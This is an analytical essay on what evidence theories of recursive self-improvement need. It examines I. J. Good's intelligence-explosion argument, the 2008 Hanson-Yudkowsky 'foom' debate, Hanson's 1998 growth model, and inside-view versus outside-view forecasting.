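# What evidence do theories of recursive self-improvement need?

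## What is the argument, and which of its steps need evidence?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements increase its own or its successor's ability to make further improvements. Many writers have argued that this process would lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in machine intelligence that leaves human ability far behind. The idea is about sixty years old. For most of that time it was discussed by statisticians, philosophers and bloggers, but companies and news magazines now discuss it too. Der Spiegel (2026) reported a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, that self-improving systems did not yet exist but could arrive before most institutions were ready for them.

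The best-known dispute over the idea took place in late 2008, in blog posts by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that long historical trends are suggestive but not conclusive evidence about the future. They disagreed about "foom", their word for a fast and local intelligence explosion, in which a single AI goes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of that below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. He attributed the difference to a deeper disagreement about what kind of reasoning to trust.

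Critics have often said that the whole idea of recursive self-improvement rests on armchair reasoning. A 2013 post on the economics site Econlib objected that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. Whether this criticism is fair depends on which step of the argument it is aimed at, because some steps are definitions, some are logical inferences, and only the rest make claims about the world that could be wrong.

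### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its classic form in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that later writers date to 1965. Here is the argument with his unstated steps added.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (Definition.)
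2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Fact, which hardly anyone disputes.)
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any human can. (Logic, from 1 and 2.)
4. It could design a machine more intelligent than itself. (Fact.)
5. That machine could do the same, and so could its successors, with gains that do not dwindle to nothing. (Fact.)
6. Machine intelligence would then grow explosively. (Logic, from 4 and 5, provided that each round is short.)

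Good went straight from step 3 to step 6 with the word "unquestionably", but neither of the steps in between follows from his definition. The definition compares the machine with individual humans, whereas a community of engineers would have built it, using their tools and decades of accumulated results. A machine could outperform each of those engineers individually and still fail to improve on what they had made together.

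Philosophers have tried to make the later steps more rigorous. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of premises. Prinz (2012) described the support for the last premise as a simple induction: given intelligence of some degree, one can expect intelligence of the next degree, and this seems true at every degree. This induction establishes that there is a next step, but not how large it is. If the gains were a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, intelligence would keep increasing, but the total gain would never exceed 1. Chalmers had already named the premise that would rule this out. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes him as saying that the key issue is a "proportionality thesis", which holds that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they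 can design. Logic alone cannot establish this thesis, because it is a claim about how hard it is to design minds.

### The number that Good left out

In a toy model, the first round of self-improvement yields one unit of improvement, and each unit makes q further units possible in the next round. After n rounds the total is 1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹, which depends heavily on q.

| Rounds | q = 0.9 | q = 1.0 | q = 1.1 |
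|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| Limit | 10 | none | none |

In every column, each machine designs a better one, as Good said. With q at 0.9 the total never exceeds 10, while with q at 1.1 it reaches about 57 after twenty rounds and keeps growing without limit. These two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because after five rounds the totals are 4.1 and 6.1, which a crude measure of machine intelligence could fail to distinguish.

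Yudkowsky makes the same point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A fission reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce through fission, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came later, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. So an explosion needs short rounds as well as a multiplier above 1. An AI that improves by rewriting its software might complete a round in hours, while one that has to wait for new chip factories would need years.

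Yudkowsky describes three plausible stories that give the multiplier quite different values. If most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, AI self-improvement peters out. If AI research behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades, the multiplier is slightly above 1 and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky favors a multiplier well above 1, citing human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection for each gain in mental ability. Each story depends on different facts, and analyzing the concept of intelligence cannot settle which one is right. Thorstad also challenges this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objecting that its growth assumptions are scientifically implausible.

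### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky tried to get the missing number from history. His central notion is optimisation, which he understands as search that steers outcomes into a small set of preferred possibilities. If the parts of a car were put together at random, the result would almost certainly not travel. A working car is therefore very improbable relative to random assembly, and an optimiser's strength is the degree of improbability it can produce. This can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the probability, so random sampling would produce a forty-bit result about once in a trillion tries. Human designers optimise in this sense, and so does natural selection, even though it has no mind.

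Yudkowsky's shortest statement of the thesis is a comment under Hanson's November 2008 post "AI Go Foom". Hanson had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's argument, writing that a machine can rewrite itself, gets better at doing so as it gets smarter, and must eventually overtake anything that grows more slowly. Yudkowsky instead proposed breaking the history of optimisation down into the resources, efficiency and reach of each search, fitting any reasonable set of curves to it, and then applying those curves to an AI that puts much of its output into improving its own efficiency. The result, he wrote, is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

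This partly weakens the Econlib complaint, since the argument already has a historical premise. That premise needs checking, but the comment contains little that can be checked. Yudkowsky says he wrote it in a rush, and it contains no curves, data series or value for the threshold. A fuller version followed on 1 December 2008. Its steps continue from Good's, and steps 8 to 12 are meant to supply what Good's fifth step left out.

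7. Natural selection, human thought and AI are all forms of optimisation. (Definition.)
8. Natural selection pressed on brains with roughly constant force, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. (Fact, about the past.)
9. Human brains then stayed much the same while they produced science and technology, which grew exponentially or a little faster. (Fact, about the past.)
10. An AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would feed the output of this chain back into the process that made it. (Definition of recursive self-improvement; that anyone can build such an AI is a further claim of fact.)
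11. The curves from the past still apply once the loop closes. (Fact, about the future.)
12. Curves of this kind, when they feed on themselves, either level off or shoot upwards. (Mathematics, for some curves and not for others.)

Yudkowsky supports the claim about brains with a few rough observations. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He infers that the search for better brains met no diminishing returns up to the human level. His examples of the flat outcome come from computing. A compiler (a program that translates and speeds up other programs) can process its own code and become perhaps 50 per cent faster, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised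 its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, used those to improve a few more, and then stalled.

The weakest step is the assumption that the old curves still apply. Yudkowsky acknowledges that deliberate, insightful design of minds might run into diminishing returns even though blind evolution did not, but he finds this unlikely. However, evolution and engineering search in very different ways, and the fossil record doesn't measure how quickly engineers run out of good ideas about AI.

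Yudkowsky explains the mathematics with a bond that pays ten dollars of interest a year. If you spend the interest each year, your total returns go 10, 20, 30, but if you reinvest it, they compound. Progress that depends only on time, y = f(t), is replaced by progress whose rate depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = f(y). He uses equations like this only to show why a new feedback loop should break an old trend, and he doesn't think they can really describe a self-improving AI.

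Even as an illustration, they support less than he claims. Take dy/dt = y^ε, where y is the level already reached and starts at 1. The exponent ε is an elasticity: when y rises by 1 per cent, the speed of progress rises by about ε per cent. At ε = 1, growth is exponential. At ε = 2, y becomes infinite at time 1. At ε = 0.5, however, y equals (1 + t/2)², which reaches 36 at time 10 and 121 at time 20. This growth is neither flat nor explosive. It never stops, but its percentage rate falls from 100 per cent per unit of time at the start to about 9 per cent at time 20. Any exponent between 0 and 1 produces growth of this kind, and that is a wide range rather than a keyhole. Yudkowsky has a better case for his narrower claim that *steady* exponential growth would be a coincidence once computers do the research, because it requires an exponent of exactly 1.

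Economists now use a more elaborate form of this equation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up the elasticities around every feedback loop in AI research. If the total is below 1, growth fizzles out. A total of 1 gives exponential growth, and a total above 1 gives what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that his explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the loop. The elasticities can also change, so a burst of acceleration can fade. On this account, researchers can try to estimate the missing number from the measured return on research effort.

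### Three things that "grounding" can mean

Hanson and Yudkowsky both reasoned by abstraction, which means keeping some features of a thing and ignoring the rest in order to predict its behaviour. For example, how hard a hammer strikes depends on its length and the mass of its head, not its colour, though colour would matter more if you were choosing a wall decoration. They disagreed over which features of an AI to keep. Hanson leaned towards the outside view, which forecasts a case from the record of similar past cases without modelling its details. He counted animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four earlier jumps in growth and expected the next one to resemble them. Yudkowsky took an inside view, which models the parts of the case and how they interact. An engineer would do this to calculate the path of the first moon rocket, with no earlier moon launches to go by.

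A demand that either kind of reasoning be "grounded" in data can mean quite different things.

One demand is that the theory fit past data. At a conference in Oxford, before the debate began, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory matched recorded growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised and admitted he had never thought that his view ought to produce numbers. By 2013 he had accepted a version of the idea, and proposed that each side formally state its assumed returns so that they could use historical data to rule some out. The demand is modest, and proponents of a flexible enough theory can meet it by adjusting its curves after the fact.

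Another demand is that the theory should survive tests on familiar cases, including ones its author did not have in mind. Hanson, who called this vetting, pressed for it hardest. It differs from the first demand because a curve drawn through the history of brains and technology may match that history perfectly and still be useless for understanding firms, laboratories or software projects.

The last is that the theory should predict results that nobody has yet seen. This is harder to fake, but a successful prediction does not always support the claim that matters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to forecast the computers of 2008, and Yudkowsky judged that he "more or less nailed it". Moravec also forecast that those machines would match the human brain in raw power. Yudkowsky could find no evidence either way for that claim, because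 nobody knew how to write the software needed to test it.

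## Should a theory prove itself on familiar cases first?

Hanson thought a theory should prove itself on familiar cases first, and he began by objecting to the words "surface" and "deep". Yudkowsky, in *The Weak Inside View*, had contrasted "surface" extrapolation of trends with reasoning at a deeper causal level. Hanson replied on 19 November 2008, in the post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that no feature of a thing is deep or shallow in itself.

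His example was the hammer. To decide whether to hold one up in a lightning storm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. To judge how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, you need its volume and mass. To predict when powered hammers will replace it, you need the cost and weight of both tools and the human energy each takes. Comparing a hammer to a mask by texture and colour helps you choose a wall decoration, but doesn't help with the tool kit. Hanson therefore judged an abstraction by how much insight it gave for the purpose at hand, and did not accept that his growth trends were shallow and Yudkowsky's talk of optimisation deep.

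Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asking how anyone knows which features of the hammer matter. Volume and mass aren't enough to judge whether something suits a tool kit, because a thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be very hard to pack. You notice that shape matters by picturing the packing, so you use causal reasoning to choose the features before you compare anything. He also pointed out that Hanson's examples all assess the hammer directly, whereas Hanson's forecast for AI made its prediction by grouping AI with farming and industry. Hanson replied that people always have to make sense of new things with abstractions collected from old ones.

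Yudkowsky was right that somebody has to choose the features, and a bare list of similar events doesn't explain the choice. But you can know where an abstraction came from without knowing whether it works, because people can picture a causal process vividly and still get it wrong. A commenter under *Whence Your Abstractions?* also pointed out that Yudkowsky's category of "optimization process" was open to the same charge of vagueness as Hanson's "singularity", since both were very broad.

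### Testing where much is known

A self-improving AI can be described with any number of abstractions, so a forecaster needs some way to choose among them. Hanson proposed one on 3 December 2008 in "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that new theories are "way too easy" to invent, so people should first test each one "near", on matters they already know a lot about, and apply only the successful ones "far", to matters they know little about.

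He gave three examples. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on short-run questions, where many similar forecasts can soon be checked and compared with those of other methods. Someone who claims to know how Newton and Einstein reached their insights should look for the same process in ordinary insights, because there are too few geniuses to study. And an astronomer who proposes that a new kind of matter fills the vast voids of distant space should find or make some of it nearby before relying on it.

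These examples are easier than the one in dispute. A new kind of matter would presumably behave much the same in a laboratory as in a distant void, but a self-improving AI may differ in kind from anything researchers can examine now. If it does, a theory could pass every test on familiar cases and still be wrong about self-improving AI.

Hanson believed that growth economics met this standard. Although he had trained in physics and philosophy and had spent nine years as a computer researcher, he relied here mainly on economists' abstractions. He described foom in their terms as a sudden speed-up in growth that comes from a wider feedback channel, in a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists had studied such systems for decades, checking their models against each other and against data. Yudkowsky had developed his own abstractions, which few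 other analysts had adopted or applied to a variety of events.

Yudkowsky objected that history rarely "verifies" an abstraction, because several abstractions usually fit the same record. He gave economists' models of how people combine ideas as an example. Hanson answered that "verify" was a very high standard and that he had asked theorists only to "vet and validate". He defined neither phrase, but the natural reading is that verifying a theory means showing that it is true and its rivals false, while vetting it means trying it on many cases and finding that it keeps being useful. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, kept being useful for two centuries even though it is not exactly true.

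Hanson asked whether any research supported Yudkowsky's claim that brain evolution met no diminishing returns, and said the result should be publishable with rather more analysis than Yudkowsky had offered. Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had looked, but said his point was supported well enough by the fact that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought this was far from sufficient. He was right even by the lower standard, because vetting a theory requires many cases, and a comparison of two species is only one.

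### Could the rule have predicted humans?

Yudkowsky then asked how Hanson would have applied the rule to the advent of human intelligence, using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what other evidence early observers would have had nearby, and that some might well have had too little "to do a decent job".

This concession is significant because the rule can leave a forecaster with nothing useful to say about the most important event in millions of years. That doesn't mean those observers should have trusted an untested theory instead, since they could have invented thousands, nearly all wrong, with no way to pick out the right one. Yudkowsky himself doubted that he would have foreseen amoebas and birds if he had been there to watch the first self-copying molecule. Such observers should have been very uncertain. That counts against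 confident forecasts of foom, but also against Hanson's estimate of less than 1 per cent. If well-tested abstractions can miss a change as large as the arrival of humans, they cannot by themselves justify odds that low.

Yudkowsky also asked about the financial crisis, which was only a few months old. Some people had predicted it well enough to make money, and he wanted to know whether Hanson's advice would have helped anyone do that. In the published exchange, Hanson answered only the question about humans. When Hanson defended growth economics the next day as the standard approach, Yudkowsky replied that financial models that did not allow house prices to fall had been standard too.

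The comparison identifies a condition that Hanson left out. Years of use support a model only if the cases varied in the respect that matters for the forecast. A lender who had tested a model only on a decade of rising prices did not know whether it would work when prices fell. The comparison is unfair to growth economists in one way, since they have studied booms, slumps and stagnation in many countries, but in 2008 no economist had data on an economy whose researchers speed up along with its computers.

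### The dispute over Hanson's 1998 model

Yudkowsky pressed this point with a thought experiment. Suppose that the computers of 1970 had been able to run a researcher equal to a human, in real time. Would Moore's law have continued just as it did? He asked which abstractions Hanson would use to answer, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted them. Hanson pointed to a paper of his own. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an unpublished manuscript from 1998, had adapted the Solow-Swan model, a standard account of growth in which output depends on labour, capital and technology. He added computers as a separate input and let machines do human work:

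Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L is labour, which is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers. The exponents are elasticities. While machine workers cost too much to use, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Once they are cheap enough, firms can make as many as they want, and labour's 0.25 in effect joins the 0.02 that belongs to computers. The steady growth rate g is then

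g = (a + s × n + m × c) / (0.5 − m)

where s is the elasticity that belongs to human labour and m the elasticity that belongs to computers. Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year (a), that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent (n), and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year (c). With humans doing the work, s is 0.25 and m is 0.02, and output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. With machines doing it, s is 0 and m is 0.27, and output grows by 45 per cent. The top of the fraction becomes five times larger, because rapidly falling prices take over from slow population growth, and the bottom shrinks by half.

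He also tried a version with "learning by doing", in which technology improves as people gain experience of production. The two versions produce very different results as machines take over human work.

| How technology improves | Elasticity left to human labour | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed rates | 0.25 | 16 years |
| At fixed rates | 0.241 | 14 years |
| At fixed rates | 0.05 | 27 months |
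| At fixed rates | 0 | 18 months |
| With experience | 0.25 | 16 years |
| With experience | 0.241 | 13 months |
| With experience | 0.24 | no fixed time, as growth keeps accelerating |

Yudkowsky complained that the paper never mentions minds that think faster than humans and treats Moore's law as an outside trend unaffected by the new machine workers. Hanson replied that he had used learning by doing, the simplest standard model of growth from within. He added that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought.

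Yudkowsky and Hanson were describing different parts of the paper. The main models treat falling computer prices as an outside input, as Yudkowsky said. Learning by doing appears in one short variation, which Hanson set aside to keep his estimates conservative. The model measures labour by counting humans and machines, so a machine that thinks a hundred times faster could enter it only as a hundred workers.

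Yudkowsky denied that having a hundred times as many researchers is equivalent to having researchers who work a hundred times as fast. Software managers know that a hundred times as many programmers achieve less than the original programmers would if given a hundred times as long. He then argued that a laboratory with chips a hundred times faster could run a hundred times as many researchers, the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or any mixture. It would choose whatever worked best, so it must gain at least as much as if it had a hundred times as long to work. But this is true only of the thinking, and if a chip project spends half its time waiting for factories and physical tests, thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project slightly less than twice as fast. Still, Hanson eventually agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately.

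By 2013 Yudkowsky was complaining more broadly that the paper doesn't try to model an agent smarter than any human, or address whether such an agent could invent smarter ones. He was right. In the paper's model, machines can replace human workers, but there is no variable for intelligence beyond the human level, so the model leaves out the disputed step of Good's argument.

The table suggests a further problem, which neither man raised in the exchange. Both versions reproduce the familiar doubling time of 16 years. Then the same small transfer of work to machines, from 0.25 to 0.241, gives 14 years in the version without learning and 13 months in the version with it. The version with learning is so sensitive because its growth rate is a fraction whose denominator falls from about 0.088 to about 0.006 and then turns negative. Other standard growth models are just as sensitive. The Foundation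 for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* discusses one that is notorious for its "knife edge conditions", because an exponent even slightly below 1 brings back diminishing returns. So Hanson's trusted tools, fitted to the same past growth, gave forecasts that differed by a factor of more than ten.

### How much vetting is enough?

Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions it takes to turn a standard model into an unvetted one. The question was a fair one for this paper, because Hanson had described his method as standard tools applied to "a non-standard economic assumption", that computers will be able to replace most human labour. He had also assumed stronger diminishing returns than growth theorists often favour. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky argued that if the paper still counted as vetted, so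 should a model of faster researchers that departed no further from the standard one. He wanted Hanson to state his criterion and apply it evenly, because otherwise people could call a model unvetted whenever they disliked its conclusion.

Yudkowsky said that an obvious model of this kind needed even fewer new assumptions, but he did not write it out. He probably meant one in which researchers take eighteen months to double the speed of computers, then move onto the new computers and think twice as fast. The next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the infinite series ends within three years. This model adds only one assumption to Moore's law, yet it predicts infinitely fast computers. A model therefore cannot be judged by how many assumptions it adds, since a single bad one can ruin it and several harmless ones may not matter.

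Hanson's answer about the single quantity of labour explained how economists build simple models, but not how anyone can tell when a model has passed vetting. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he called the lack of vetting his main criticism of AI risk discussions. He suggested looking for examples to see which abstract claims hold in them, and checking related abstractions against each other. But he also wrote that "there is no general answer", and that each academic field teaches its own tests.

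A commenter replied to *Vet Abstractions* that respected communities have been badly wrong, as doctors were before the twentieth century and physicists before the seventeenth. The commenter thought these communities improved only when they tied their claims to something anyone could check, such as experimental data or mathematical proof. This is a good reason not to measure vetting by the number of people involved. During the 2008 debate, Hanson put the number of researchers in growth economics in the thousands in one comment and in the hundreds in another, and the lower figure did not weaken his argument.

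Growth economists have since taken up the question. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) brought "singularities" and "superintelligence" into growth theory by modelling AI as the latest form of automation, a process more than two hundred years old. Work like this lets critics who know the data examine the idea. But the model assumes that AI belongs with electricity and the combustion engine, so it cannot test that grouping, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputed.

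Hanson's rule is most convincing as a reason to put less confidence in untested theories. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that high confidence in a fast take-off was unreasonable in the early 2000s, because proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slow one. When other people later published such arguments, a number of readers moved towards the slower view.

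Here is how the discount might work, using invented numbers. Suppose that one new theory in ten is sound, that sound theories pass a given test 90 per cent of the time, and that unsound ones pass it 30 per cent of the time. Each pass then triples the odds that the theory is sound. Three independent passes raise the chance that it is sound from 10 per cent to 25, then 50, then 75. How many passes to require depends on what you want to use the theory for, since none of these figures is a natural threshold.

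A theory that is sound for familiar cases may still fail on the unfamiliar one. If it has an even chance of carrying over, the 75 per cent falls to about 38. An untested rival designed for the unfamiliar case would still be at 10 per cent, so the tested theory would fall behind only if its chance of carrying over were below about 13 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about that chance, and further tests of growth models on economies run by humans would do little to settle it.

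## Can reasoning from causes justify confidence without precedents?

Yudkowsky thought the right way to forecast depends on the kind of problem, and in his post "The Weak Inside View" (18 November 2008) he divided problems into three kinds. In one kind, each part behaves predictably. Engineers can check a computer chip before it is made, for example. He called this the strong inside view. In another kind, problems closely resemble earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about them, so the outside view works best. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays.

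An event can also have new kinds of causes. Yudkowsky argued that past cases then mislead, because a different process produced them, and that nobody knows the parts well enough to calculate the outcome. That leaves the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causes and draws loose, qualitative conclusions, but only on questions where the support strongly favors one answer.

He put his own theory in this last group, though he had never thought of trying to get numbers from it until Hanson's question at Oxford. He had once used Moore's law to estimate when computers would match the human brain, but gave this up after realising that the hardware an AI needs depends on how good its algorithms are. After that, he would say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should halve. He admitted that he had worked out the three-way division partly after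 reaching this conclusion.

### Engineers who think a million times faster

Yudkowsky's main example is a graph by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The graph extended Moore's law smoothly past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, to the point where it would buy one a billion times as powerful. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why the trend should continue at the same pace once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied on the spot that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going.

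Yudkowsky thought this got cause and effect the wrong way round. His argument runs as follows.

1. Human engineers produced Moore's law, by inventing better tools, theories and factories.
2. Their brains ran at the same speed throughout.
3. The time they took over each generation of chips depended partly on how fast they thought.
4. Suppose that better-designed minds, thinking a million times faster, took over the work.
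5. Chips should then improve faster than the old trend predicts.

At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky found it absurd that engineers thinking this fast would still need eighteen months for their next generation of chips. He chose a million because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so a speed-up of that size is physically possible.

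The fourth step of the argument is a supposition, so the argument doesn't show whether anyone can build such engineers. It also doesn't show what shape the new curve would take, and Yudkowsky allowed that computing might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop. He objected only to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it, so he accepted extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, when the same sort of engineers would be doing the work.

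Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as engineers became better at improving them. This could happen, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and Yudkowsky was right to want a reason to expect it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. They had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a trade-off called the Phillips curve, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from years when the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and acted accordingly, and the relation shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that, in general, a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour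 when the policy changes. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Moore's law, treating a change in the engineers' speed like a change in policy.

In 2008 he could not think of a case where causal reasoning had beaten a trend line when the two conflicted. The Phillips curve is a good candidate. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s, before the worst of the inflation, that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last once people expected prices to rise. Their argument was mainly about direction, like the weak inside view. But this is a single success, picked out afterwards. Hanson doubted that the weak inside view was reliable, and wanted a list of past questions with the predictions made using each style of analysis and which had been right.

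The second half of the critique has fared less well. Lucas and his followers hoped to find "deep" causes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, that would stay the same when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested this in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* Using American data from 1966 to 1997, they compared simple equations based on past inflation and output with equations derived from such causes, which also model people's expectations of the future. The simple equations accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in inflation and 90 per cent of the variation in output, while the deeper ones accounted for practically none. The comparison is rough because the two kinds had to be estimated by different methods. Some of the deeper models also appeared less stable when policy changed.

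Economists disagree about why the simple equations held up. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* argues that past policy changes were too modest to affect such equations much, even if Lucas was right. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* finds that the critique matters in practice once the analysis allows for changes in the size of the equations' random errors.

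The Lucas critique gives Yudkowsky good reason to distrust the old trend, because a million-fold increase in the speed of thought is a large change. But it offers much less support for the causal model he uses instead. That model could have the causes wrong, in which case it might predict less accurately than the trend line.

### Hemlock and the parts of a mind

Yudkowsky was confident in reasoning from causes because he thought people could predict an unknown whole from its known parts. *Whence Your Abstractions?* illustrates this with Socrates's death from drinking hemlock. One forecaster predicts his death because other people who drank hemlock died. Another has never seen anyone drink it, but has studied Socrates's biochemistry and knows how organic molecules behave. This forecaster predicts that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between Socrates's nerves and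 muscles.

A commenter complained that Yudkowsky had matched a five-year-old, who reasons from past cases, against a college graduate, who reasons from causes. For Socrates, reasoning from past cases is safer. If everyone who drank hemlock has died, the next drinker very probably will too, whereas a chemist might have overlooked some enzyme that breaks the poison down. Reasoning from causes is useful when there are no earlier cases, as with a newly invented compound, and self-improving AI is closer to that situation. But reasoning from causes takes a great deal of knowledge. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though their developers know far more about molecules than anyone knows about the parts of intelligence.

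The same commenter asked how much anyone knew about the underlying mechanics. Yudkowsky answered in 2013, when he returned to Fermi's reactor. Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a reaction somewhere between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Someone who had only extended the graph of neutron intensity, or kept adding bricks to see what happened, might have caused a disaster. Fermi could make the calculation because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind's algorithms. By Yudkowsky's own division, Fermi's calculation was an example of the strong inside view, so its success does little to support the weak inside view.

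Yudkowsky later attacked the opposite habit, blind empiricism, in which people distrust theories so much that they won't predict what an experiment will show. He described three conversations, warning that his accounts were one-sided. In one, he asked to see the code for AI experiments before hearing the results, to test whether he could predict them. The other person seemed to think he wanted to predict instead of experimenting. In another, the founder of a start-up was in a hurry to show users an early version of a product. Yudkowsky predicted that users would not want it, because it was not yet the best tool for anything they were trying to do. He was right, and he thought the founder had learned very little from this.

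Another reason he wanted predictions about AI was that, once systems are smarter than people, an experimenter who cannot foresee a disaster might not survive it. This is a good defence of having theories, but it also raises the standard for his own. He wanted predictions on record so that results could count against the theory, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo later demanded the same of him. A forecast that progress "should speed up" is hard to test because both a 1 per cent gain and a millionfold gain would satisfy it.

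### Who decides that support is lopsided?

Under the weak inside view, we can draw a conclusion only when the support strongly favors one side, but Yudkowsky gave no way to measure how strongly it does. The person who judges this is often the one who proposed the causal explanation.

Yudkowsky argued that the outside view has a similar weakness, because anyone with an answer already in mind can choose the group of cases that supports it. In their mailing-list exchange *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested collecting past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why they should not instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. By 2010 he was calling this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped self-improving AI with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly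 never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a group, it would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

*Taboo “Outside View”* later argued that people had stretched the term well beyond the method that forecasting research supports. That research is strongest where the next case differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other, as with student essays. The first self-improving AI would differ from earlier cases by more than that.

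But Yudkowsky conceded that people can disagree about causes too, since two people may each find a different causal model obvious. He thought they could at least break the models down and check the pieces against evidence, whereas he saw no way to continue once each had chosen a different group of past cases. This is an advantage if someone does the checking. Hanson replied to *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded their abstractions are. He added that inside views tend to involve longer chains of inference. Confidence should fall sharply as uncertain steps are added. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, a conclusion that needs five steps is 59 per cent likely, and one that needs ten is 35 per cent likely.

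One practical check is whether people who reject the wider theory still accept the claim. The claim about fast engineers does well on this check. Hanson agreed in 2008 that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately, and his own extrapolation had the economy doubling every week to month after the next jump, compared with about fifteen years now. Although he told Yudkowsky there was a quarter to a half chance that the series of jumps would not continue, both men expected machine intelligence to bring much faster growth. But after discussing the same arguments about foom, they gave it probabilities that differed by more than a factor of ten, so the support for foom does not look lopsided.

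### From faster to explosive

Yudkowsky's simplest model does get from faster researchers to an explosion. Let S be the speed of computers, starting at 1. If human engineers double it every eighteen months, then dS/dt = S, with time measured in units of about 26 months. Now let the researchers run on the computers they design. They do S times as much thinking in each unit of time, so the equation becomes dS/dt = S², and its solution is S = 1/(1 − t). Speed becomes infinite after one unit, or about 26 months. (The version with separate doublings takes 36.)

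Yudkowsky did not believe the model's infinite result, but he thought the model contained an important hint. He argued that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevented the explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could not have sustained exponential progress. This argument treats research effort as constant. But the chip manufacturer Intel put exponentially more hours of research into successive chips, so the same record could have other explanations.

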